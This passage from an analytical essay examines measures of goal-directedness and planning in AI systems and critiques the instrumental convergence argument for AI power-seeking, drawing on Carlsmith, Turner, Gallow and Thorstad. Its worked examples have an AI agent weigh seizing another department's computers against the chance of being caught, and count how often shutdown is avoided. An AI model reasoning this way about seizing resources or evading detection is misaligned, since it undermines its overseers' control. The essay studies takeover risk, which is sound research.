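Here π′(D | S) is the probability of the system's action under the model policy, 1/n is the probability of that action under random guessing, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. If the system makes several choices, the formula sums the bracketed term over all of them.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model policies for a single choice have the form

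π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / (the sum of the same expression over all actions),

where β stands for how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, the average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. The measure shows how closely the mouse's movements depend on the cheese, whether it seeks the cheese or avoids it.

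The score does not depend on how the mouse decides. A mouse that pictures each side and compares them, one that has learned over many trials to turn towards the smell, and a clockwork one built to do so would all earn 0.69 if they reached the cheese every time. Chiappetta and Mahari's test of intentionality, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), gives its lowest score for purpose to systems that represent no goal and simply react. The clockwork mouse would get that lowest score, even though it would get the highest on MacDermott and colleagues' scale.

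A good planner can have a low score, too. MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and computed the best possible policy each time. As the goal became easier, the score with respect to that goal fell, although every policy was optimal. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, since success at something easy is weak evidence of trying. However, a planner with easy goals may therefore get a very low score.

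The score also depends on which goals the observer thinks to test. If the analysis leaves out a goal the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. However, any system whose actions are fully predictable gets the top score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. They add that the score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, so a goal that predicts behaviour well there may not do so elsewhere.

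Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective property. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour on the grid fits all three. In another example, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns, so moving at random looks the same as pursuing the hole. They argue that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they already treat MEG as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables. The objection is stronger against anyone who takes a high score to show that there is a goal inside the machine.

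### What later measures changed

MEG mixes up willingness and ability. A system that misses its goal half the time may lack the skill, or it may not be applying the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do given its own abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same abilities − random performance).

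A model scores 0.5 for goal-directedness if it builds a 16 cm tower when random choices would average 15 cm and full use of its skills would produce 17 cm. A model with poor building skills can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues estimated each ability with a separate test. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two of a handful of blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained a random error. In a separate test, the models had only to estimate a block's height, and the researchers simulated how tall a tower would be with estimates that accurate. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements. None of the eight models, tested in March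 and April 2025, was fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

This better measures how hard a system tries, but it doesn't show whether the system tries by predicting results. Everitt and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the number of measurements as a separate sign of persistence. Some models got stuck in a loop and repeated the same output, which looks like diligence if one only counts measurements.

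In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grid mazes, and trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. The reconstruction was right for about 70% of the squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. These moves may be sensible choices based on a faulty map, though judged by behaviour alone they look like lapses in pursuing the goal. Carlsmith's definition depends on this distinction between a system's goals and its beliefs. The study doesn't quite establish that the model used the map to choose its moves, because altering its internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered all its layers at once.

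### Consequentialism and pseudoconsequentialism

Consequentialist cognition, as Arbital describes it, comes much closer to agentic planning. The main difference is execution, which only agentic planning requires.

The Arbital account also distinguishes systems by the range of consequences they can predict. A chess program predicts only what will happen on the board, while a person can see that a good move may win a game, that the game may win a tournament, and that the prize money could pay for a rental car to fetch milk from the supermarket. Carlsmith includes this difference under strategic awareness rather than in the definition of planning.

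Arbital uses "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their results, but without using a model or forecasting those results. Natural selection is the main example. Spiders spin webs, roughly speaking, because the webs will catch prey, but evolution involved no prediction that they would. Spiders that built better webs left more descendants, so the genes behind those webs spread. A program that learns to play Pong may work the same way, repeating paddle movements that won points before. Those movements still lead to victory as long as the game stays the same.

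The difference shows when circumstances change. Human desires evolved when sex tended to produce children. Contraception broke that link, and natural selection did not immediately adjust. A planner whose objective was to have as many descendants as possible would have stopped using contraception as soon as it understood what contraception does.

This contrast seems to favour planning as the criterion for dangerous systems. But according to Arbital, reasoning about convergent strategies, such as resisting shutdown, generally relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism". If so, a system might acquire such strategies without planning, and Carlsmith's criterion would exclude it.

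There are good reasons to believe the claim. Trees compete for light and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so selection has produced ways to gain resources and survive in organisms that don't forecast anything. Training could do the same in an AI system. Suppose a system learns a game in which collecting fuel early usually leads to a higher score. Reinforcement learning will strengthen fuel-collecting whether or not the system can predict what the fuel will be used for.

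However, training can reinforce a strategy such as collecting fuel only after the system has tried it and it has worked. A planner can work out that fuel would be useful and look for it without ever having done so before. The worst outcome in Carlsmith's argument, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, has never happened, so no system can have learned to cause it from past success.

A learned habit might still carry over from small cases to large ones. A system that has learned to get around whatever interrupts its work could do the same to an engineer who tries to switch it off. Carlsmith is open to restating the argument in terms of how training generalises to new situations. But anyone making that argument would have to show that the system's training rewarded similar behaviour and that the behaviour would carry over.

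Arbital's entry gives some support to planning as the criterion. It attributes the worrying strategies to "some degree of consequentialism, combined with some degree of grasping the relevant domains", which is close to Carlsmith's combination of agentic planning and strategic awareness. It also notes that natural selection, which does not plan, eventually produced humans, who do. A training process that rewards success might likewise produce a planner, which would meet Carlsmith's criterion even though the training process does not.

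Carlsmith's argument is so general because it relies on the inference that if something would be useful, a system can be expected to pursue it. This inference holds only if the system plans, although some convergent strategies do not require planning. Harm from processes that do not plan therefore needs a separate argument.

### Six cases compared

Whether someone is planning can depend on the day. On an ordinary morning, a commuter who drives the usual route without thinking arrives at the same time and by the same roads as one who planned it, so the two have equal optimization power and equal goal-directedness. The difference in their thinking may show only when a bridge closes. If the habitual driver hears about the closure on the radio and still heads for the bridge, they are following a cached policy, a stored rule that worked before, but if they turn off early, they have gone back to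 planning.

A language model's measured optimization power depends on what we rank. Suppose a model has written an excellent business plan. If we rank texts by quality, its optimization power is enormous, because almost no random string of characters is a good business plan. If we rank outcomes by the business's profits, the model has achieved nothing until somebody acts on the plan. Whether the model also contains something like the reasoning of the people whose writing it learned from is a separate question.

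A company that forecasts sales, compares products by expected profit and launches the one it prefers is planning, even if no employee understands the whole plan. It may be less goal-directed than its best managers, because departments can work against each other. Carlsmith classes corporations as human agents in his argument, because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. He notes that a fully automated company would lack those constraints.

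| Case | Agentic planning | Optimization power | Goal-directedness | Consequentialist cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Modest, ranking temperatures by closeness to the setting | High towards the set temperature | No; its designers did the forecasting |
| Natural selection | No | Very high over many generations, ranking organisms by reproduction | High in stable surroundings, lower after a sudden change | Pseudoconsequentialist |
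| Chess engine that searches ahead | Yes, within the game | High, ranking games by their result | High towards winning | Yes, about the board only |
| Habitual commuter | Little on an ordinary day; yes when a closed road forces a new choice | The same on an ordinary day as for a driver who planned the route | High towards getting to work | Pseudoconsequentialist on an ordinary day |
| Language model asked for a business plan | Not shown by the plan alone | Very high, ranking texts; none, ranking profits, until someone acts on the plan | Perhaps high towards answering the request; not shown towards profit | Not shown by the plan alone |
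| Company | Yes, through its staff and procedures | Often high, ranking outcomes by profit | Varies with how well its departments work together | Yes, spread across many people |

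## Why systems that weigh consequences have reasons to seek power

The instrumental convergence argument, which Omohundro and Bostrom developed and Carlsmith restated, has three steps. More power makes most objectives easier to achieve. A system that predicts and compares the results of its options can recognize this. By default, it will therefore take the usefulness of power into account when it chooses.

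Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the sort of thing that is useful to many different agents, whatever their goals, so, as he acknowledges, power is useful almost by definition. Real-world examples include money, computing power, energy, skilled labour and social influence. He also suggests thinking of power as having more options. Other things being equal, an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

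As an example of AI systems discovering this, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI systems to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, so neither team was rewarded for controlling objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with the blocks, and the seekers learned to get in with a ramp. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. But it is unclear how much these systems planned, and OpenAI was not trying to discourage them from taking things. The experiment shows that the usefulness of resources can shape what a system learns to do, but that is not enough to establish the argument.

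Carlsmith's version of the argument is about misaligned behaviour, which he defines as unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but the system is not seeking power in the relevant sense. It would be if it hacked into other computers to get better at supplying town A, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith predicts that a system will seek power in some circumstance C, by default, if

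- (a) it would be planning towards problematic objectives in C,
- (b) seeking power in C would promote those objectives, and
- (c) the models it plans with are good enough for it to recognise this.

Carlsmith admits that he tried to build the validity of this prediction into his definitions, through the "close enough" standard. The prediction therefore holds for any system that fully meets the definitions, but it is harder to show that a real system meets them. He warns that the prediction may fail for looser versions of the concepts, and that people may switch between loose and strict versions without noticing. For example, calling a system a planner because it breaks tasks into steps does not show that it will respond to the usefulness of power.

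### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent has to finish a large data analysis by this evening. It can start now on its own computer, with a 0.6 chance of finishing in time, or it can first take over another department's computers, which would raise the chance to 0.9. The agent values finishing in time at 1 and not finishing at 0, so the two options have expected values of 0.6 and 0.9, and a planner that compares them will take over the computers.

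A system with a cached policy might start the task straight away because that worked in training. It would do the same even if the extra computers made success certain, since it never compares the two options. A different cached policy might take the computers if training had rewarded similar behaviour, but it would do so because of those past rewards, not because it had compared a 0.9 chance of success with a 0.6 chance.

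Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that someone will catch the agent taking the computers and stop the analysis, an outcome the agent values at −1. Taking the computers is now worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14,

which is much less than 0.6, so the same planner with the same objective leaves the computers alone. It would take them only if it put the chance of someone catching it below about 0.16. Even if it didn't mind getting caught, and valued that at 0 instead of −1, taking the computers would be worth only 0.54, because an agent that someone has stopped can't finish its analysis.

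The computers would still be just as useful to the agent if it had them. Gallow makes the general point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even if power would be valuable for an agent to have, the argument for catastrophe also needs the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because of the time involved and the risk of failure. Some people reply that getting resources would cost a superintelligent system very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

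Carlsmith considered a similar objection in 2021, that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He replied that this is largely because of their circumstances. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Gallow and Carlsmith can both be right, because whether a planner seeks power depends on what it would have to do to get it.

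In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument. Sharadin accepts that agents have a reason to do whatever promotes their goals. Every agent would have a reason to press a magic button that immediately achieved one of its goals, whatever those goals were. Bostrom's argument requires acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources to be almost as universally helpful as pressing this button. Sharadin argues that this doesn't follow from existing philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal, whether they define it by probability or by how well an action fits the goal. The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in the worked example is an assumption. Someone defending the general argument has to show that something similar holds for nearly every goal, and for far more resources than a few computers.

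### Carlsmith's 2025 conditions

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that people too often leave instrumental convergence vague, and that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the details. An AI system might have some incentive to seek power and still have stronger reasons not to. He therefore divided the conditions the argument needs into three groups, which he calls agency, motivation and incentive prerequisites.

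The agency prerequisites are that the system can plan, that planning drives its behaviour in the case at hand, that it carries out its plans coherently, and that it considers options that involve seeking power in unintended ways. The motivation prerequisites are that it cares at least a little about causing certain outcomes, and that it looks far enough ahead to acquire power and then use it. The incentive prerequisite is that its options and motivations together make seeking power the rational choice.

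Carlsmith compares the best option that involves seeking power with the best one that doesn't. Four attitudes affect the comparison. He calls them satisfaction (how much the system likes the best alternative to seeking power), ambition (how much it wants the power), inhibition (how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it) and failure aversion (how much it dislikes trying and failing). His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how strongly she objects to stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

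This resembles Shulman's earlier comparison between aggression and cooperation, but it separates the appeal of power from any reluctance about the means. The agent in the worked example had no such reluctance. If it disliked taking other people's computers enough to subtract more than 0.3 from the value of doing so, it would leave them alone even if nobody could catch it. Carlsmith assumes only that a real system gives more weight to results it considers more likely, not that it calculates expected values strictly or has a consistent utility function.

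| Condition | How the agent could fail it and leave the computers alone | Carlsmith's 2025 view of existing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | It can't work out that more computers would help | Met, at least weakly |
| Planning-driven behaviour | It could compare the options if asked, but starts out of habit | Met, at least weakly |
| Coherent execution | It decides to take the computers, then drops the plan for something else | Met, at least weakly |
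| Consideration of power-seeking options | It never considers taking the computers | Hard to evaluate |
| Concern for outcomes | It has no preference about whether the analysis gets finished | Met, at least weakly |
| Long enough time horizon | It cares only about the next minute, before the computers would be of any use | Hard to evaluate |
| Incentives that favour seeking power | A 0.4 chance that someone will catch it outweighs the benefit | Left open; unclear even for future superintelligent agents |

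It matters whether planning drives a system's behaviour, because a system can benefit from an outcome it never aimed at. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith counts an AI system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help it take over.

Carlsmith expects future agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI systems that can run an experiment or complete a week-long coding project, and such a system has to plan, follow through and care about the result. He is less sure about time horizons, because many useful tasks are short and there is little commercial demand for planning over unlimited periods. But a system might develop concerns with no time limit by accident, for instance if it interpreted "harmlessness" as minimising harm even in the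 distant future.

Carlsmith thinks the case for the incentive prerequisites is much less clear. He thinks earlier writers could pass over them because they imagined a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and if it has an inhibition about one method it can probably find another, so it needs only a slight preference for having taken over. In the worked example, this is like reducing the agent's chance of being caught to zero, which makes taking the computers worth 0.9 again. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have this kind of advantage, but not obvious, since other AI systems only somewhat weaker would already exist and could help to restrain it. The older argument therefore relies heavily on an assumption about the balance of power, which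 planning ability alone does not justify.

### Options the system never considers

A system that plans can fail to seek power because it never considers doing so. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes a version of the grid system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but doesn't consider any plan that involves seeking power. Training might produce such a system, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe, and this could discourage the system from thinking about it at all. Carlsmith wrote that it would be great news for safety if such systems proved easy to train.

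But he suspected that it would be "a delicate dance". The system would have a world model good enough to show that power would help, but would have to keep overlooking this. People do seem to overlook some options, and most rarely consider murder when making plans. But murder would not serve most people's objectives, because they are strongly opposed to it and it would have terrible consequences for them. Carlsmith expected that people whose objectives murder did serve, such as sociopaths in a lawless place, would consider it much more often.

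The 2025 essay distinguishes these cases more clearly. An employee who has never thought of embezzling money may be someone who would immediately reject the idea, and so can be trusted even after it occurs to them. A guiltless sociopath may simply have failed to notice that robbing an elderly neighbour would be profitable, in which case the neighbour is safe only until the sociopath notices. Relying on a superintelligent system to miss options in this second way would mean relying on it to keep making mistakes by its own standards. Carlsmith adds a stranger possibility, which he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt, that a system might in some sense try not to think about plans it would choose if it considered them. Its failure to consider them would then not really be a mistake.

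### From some power to catastrophe

An agent that takes a few computers is still far from disempowering humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization holds that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

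Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is strong enough to support the conclusion. An agent usually has several goals, and a means that serves one may conflict with the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, most people want some power, but few would seriously harm others to get more, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

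Defenders of the argument can reply that AI systems may be misaligned and therefore lack these other goals. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that it comes in degrees. A system that gives slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument works only if the system cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or cares so much about something else that it would disempower them to achieve it.

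Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of misalignment support anything so extreme. In one of them, developers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it went on to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad argues that a language model with broad training is much less likely to make this kind of error. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

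This answer shows that the model understood the objection, but it is weak evidence about what would drive a more powerful agent. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that a capable system will probably understand what people want, because this makes it better at its tasks, and that the main difficulty is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake. Still, Thorstad is right that a misaligned planner might want only a little power, and that showing this would lead to catastrophe requires a separate argument about the strength and balance of its goals.

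### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and co-authors, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad restates them, they concern an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward, R(s), in each state s. The agent gives later rewards less weight, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is

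Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ],

where V* is the total reward from acting as well as possible from that state onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because power is about the future, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and co-authors prove that, for "most" reward functions, an agent has at least as much power in a state that gives it more options as in one that gives it fewer, and that moves which keep more options open tend to be optimal. They define "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each move.

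Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in one permanent state, or stay on and settle permanently in any of three others. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in 6 of them and one of the other three gets it in 18, so an agent that cares mostly about the long run should avoid shutdown in three-quarters of the cases. The more states an option leaves open, the more likely it is that one of them is the best.

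The theorems identify which policies would be best for an agent, not how an agent arrives at its policy. An optimal policy could come from planning or from a stored rule that happens to be right, so the results do not show that planning is what makes a system dangerous. They also do not cover training. Turner and co-authors conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. "Power" in their sense is compatible with any goal. For example, an agent that wants to save whales has more power when it is better placed to save them.

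Thorstad mainly objects to the counting of states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once inside, the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the example above, the highest reward falls inside it in 10 out of 13 cases, so most shuffled rewards favour going in. Either developers can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat its ten states as more or less the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour.

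Thorstad also questions whether shuffled rewards tell us anything about a particular agent. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who would rob her, but it does not follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes many more of the shuffled versions criminal without making the actual person any more dangerous. To predict how an AI system will behave, we need to know which goals its training makes likely. The theorems do not show this, so they cannot replace evidence about training.

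### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, called Sia, if we knew nothing about its desires. Let D(W) be how well a possible world W would satisfy Sia, and let P_A(W) be the probability of that world if Sia performs act A. The expected utility of the act is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

summed over all the possible worlds. Gallow then draws Sia's desires at random, subject to three conditions. No world has a higher average value than any other, values are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and learning the value of one world tells us nothing about the others. It follows that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. If Sia can either seize resources or not, and this is a single decision with only these two options, the chance that it prefers to seize them is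 50%.

With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √Σ P_A(W)², where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to world W. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia therefore has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

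Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five equally promising prizes, one a day, and can either take the day's prize or wait for the next. The first prize has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so Sia waits with probability 0.8. This resembles the result of Turner and co-authors, but Gallow stresses that having more choices is not the same as surviving. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, after surviving it, face the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, Sia is biased towards roulette, because it leads to more choices. A bias towards an act also doesn't make that act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion may pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely pick either.

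In the comments on an online draft of Gallow's paper, one reader imagined an agent that acts a million times. It can make small changes to the world directly, or it can first improve its technology or gather resources. The reader expected most agents with random goals to start with technology or resources. Gallow replied that two biases work against each other here. There may be more plans that begin by acquiring power, which favours them, but those plans may also be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

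The reader then objected that the 50–50 result answers the wrong question for long sequences of actions, because it compares one complete plan with another, while instrumental convergence is about how the best plans begin. Sia may be equally likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes to the world or one that first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But almost all the *best* plans could still begin by improving technology.

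The reader also proposed a version of the example in which everything is predictable and the number of available actions stays the same, so that neither of Gallow's two biases applies. The result then depends on Sia's goals. If the value of each history is independent of the others, as Gallow assumes, better technology gives Sia no advantage, because it leads to the same number of histories. But if similar outcomes have similar values, better technology can help, because small changes all lead to about the same level of satisfaction, while larger ones can reach much better outcomes. Other commenters pointed out that real goals are likely to be of this second kind. For example, someone who wants a million paperclips will be nearly as happy with 999,999. Shah's example of a twitching robot illustrates the same issue, since a utility function that can rank whole histories in any way gives no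 reason to expect power-seeking. Gallow's result is therefore a good answer to the claim that power-seeking follows from rationality alone, but a weaker answer to Carlsmith, whose planners have objectives about outcomes.

### Would a planner protect its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's five convergent means. If Sia keeps its present desires, it can later choose whichever option it now prefers, but if it changes them, it may choose something else. Sia is therefore more than 50% likely to keep its desires in a simple choice between keeping and changing them.

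Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It involves taking suitable steps towards the goals one has. If Omohundro's chess robot gives up chess and adopts checkers as its goal, it will play less chess, but it no longer has the goal of playing chess, so it is not neglecting the means to any goal it has. Whether it should have kept the old goal is a question about which ends to choose, which instrumental rationality doesn't cover.

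One commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper thought this was only a dispute over words. To this commenter, the worrying systems are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whatever one calls that attitude. Another critic, quoted in the post, suggests that AI systems may have preferences of the form E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], where V_t0 is the system's current values and s_t is the state of the world at each later time t. Such a system judges the whole future by its current values, so it will usually object to changing them.

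The timing problem is an objection to the claim that changing one's goals is irrational, but Carlsmith's prediction doesn't require that claim. If the chess robot chooses between futures by how much chess they contain, and predicts that switching to checkers will mean fewer games of chess, it will avoid the switch whether or not switching is irrational. But this depends on the robot caring now about games it will play later. A planner that only wants to win its current game has no such reason to protect its goals. The argument for goal preservation therefore depends on what a system's objectives are, as well as on its ability to plan.

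### A version without planning

Carlsmith also sketches an argument without mentioning planning or objectives. Suppose a system's behaviour brings about a certain kind of outcome across many complex situations, and we should expect it to do so in a new one. If seeking power would bring about that kind of outcome in the new situation, we should expect the system to seek power there.

For example, a developer might train an AI agent on thousands of analyses and reward it whenever it finishes on time. Some analyses require extra data or extra programs, and the agent learns to fetch the data and start the programs. It then gets a new task for which the most useful extra resource is another department's computers. If the agent has in effect learned to get whatever a task needs, it may take the computers even if it never predicts what would happen with and without them.

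This argument depends mostly on its assumption about what carries over from training. The agent's training is equally consistent with a narrower lesson, such as "get whatever the task needs from the places you are allowed to use". That lesson becomes more likely if the developer also penalised the agent for taking things without permission. Carlsmith agrees that the case for expecting power-seeking is weaker when training has rewarded good results without any observed power-seeking.

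Learned behaviour can also carry over in ways that count against the argument from generalisation. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman let simulated agents evolve in a world where trees provided shelter from predators. The agents became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them. Their habit persisted even when it no longer helped them survive. The argument requires behaviour that changes with the situation, so that the system seeks whatever would be useful there, including forms of power it has never had before.

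A system that could do this across many unfamiliar situations might well need something like planning, and Carlsmith raises this possibility himself. If a system doesn't plan, the argument applies to it only as far as we have reason to think its kind of training will generalise.

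## Judging by behaviour or by internal structure

An observer can look for planning in what a system does or in how it works inside. The two kinds of evidence can conflict, as they do for the two maze robots, one with a map and the other with a stored list of turns. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard gives more weight to behaviour, since it depends on whether describing a system as a planner helps to predict it well.

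### Behaviour as the test

Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires, with no further requirement on its internal structure.

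*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions some common arguments about AI risk, describes a laboratory rat that takes three steps to a lever when a note sounds, presses it and gets food. The experimenter then moves the rat back so that the lever is six steps away. If we predict only from the rat's past movements, we expect it to take three steps and paw at the air. If we think it is trying to reach the lever, we expect it to take six steps and press the lever. We treat the rat as an agent when we find the second prediction more likely.

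Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They considered a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. On the "device" explanation, the triangle picks each move by a fixed rule, based only on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. On the "agent" explanation, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest path, with occasional mistakes. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

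P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of the observed path averaged over all the possible goals and error rates, and M_device is its probability averaged over all the possible rules.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
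| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reactive rule would rarely have reached it. The result also depends on what the observer assumes agents can do. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent explanation was much better than the alternative if agents could change goals along the way, but worse if they could not.

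A high probability of being an agent does not imply planning. Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves and plays Go at a high level even without the program's look-ahead search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. But the short description would be just as useful for a network that only stored responses that tended to win.

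In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if they knew nothing about its mechanism. Soares argues that long projects in a complicated world always run into surprises, so a system can complete them reliably only if it keeps returning to some target. He concludes that being good at such projects is nearly the same property as wanting things in this sense. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and that an attempt to shut the system down would be one more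 obstacle.

The link between long tasks and persistence is convincing, but it doesn't show where the persistence comes from. Suppose a company builds a bridge by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next and following its advice. Together, the company and the model keep returning to the bridge whatever goes wrong, but the same model will help just as persistently with a tunnel if the company asks about that instead. The worrying systems are those whose targets people cannot change by asking for something else. A reviewer of Soares's post also raised the possibility that a system might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that it might choose integrity when the two conflict.

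### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold an intelligent conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed length of time. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as good as the programmers could make them, but the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour alone.

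The same objection applies to planning. A system could look up its actions in a table that lists, for every possible situation, the action an excellent planner would choose. It would pass any behavioural test for planning, but it would never predict the result of any action.

One reply is that nobody could build such a table. A table for a system that receives ten observations in a row, each with 1,000 possible values, would need entries for 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ histories. A real machine has much less memory, so if it responds well in a vast range of situations, it must be computing at least some of its responses. Flexible behaviour is therefore good evidence of computation, though that computation might not be planning.

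The objection also matters less if the purpose is to find dangerous systems. A table that matched a power-seeking planner in every situation would do as much harm as the planner. The more realistic problem is a system that matches a planner in every tested situation but behaves differently in a new one.

### Search as the test

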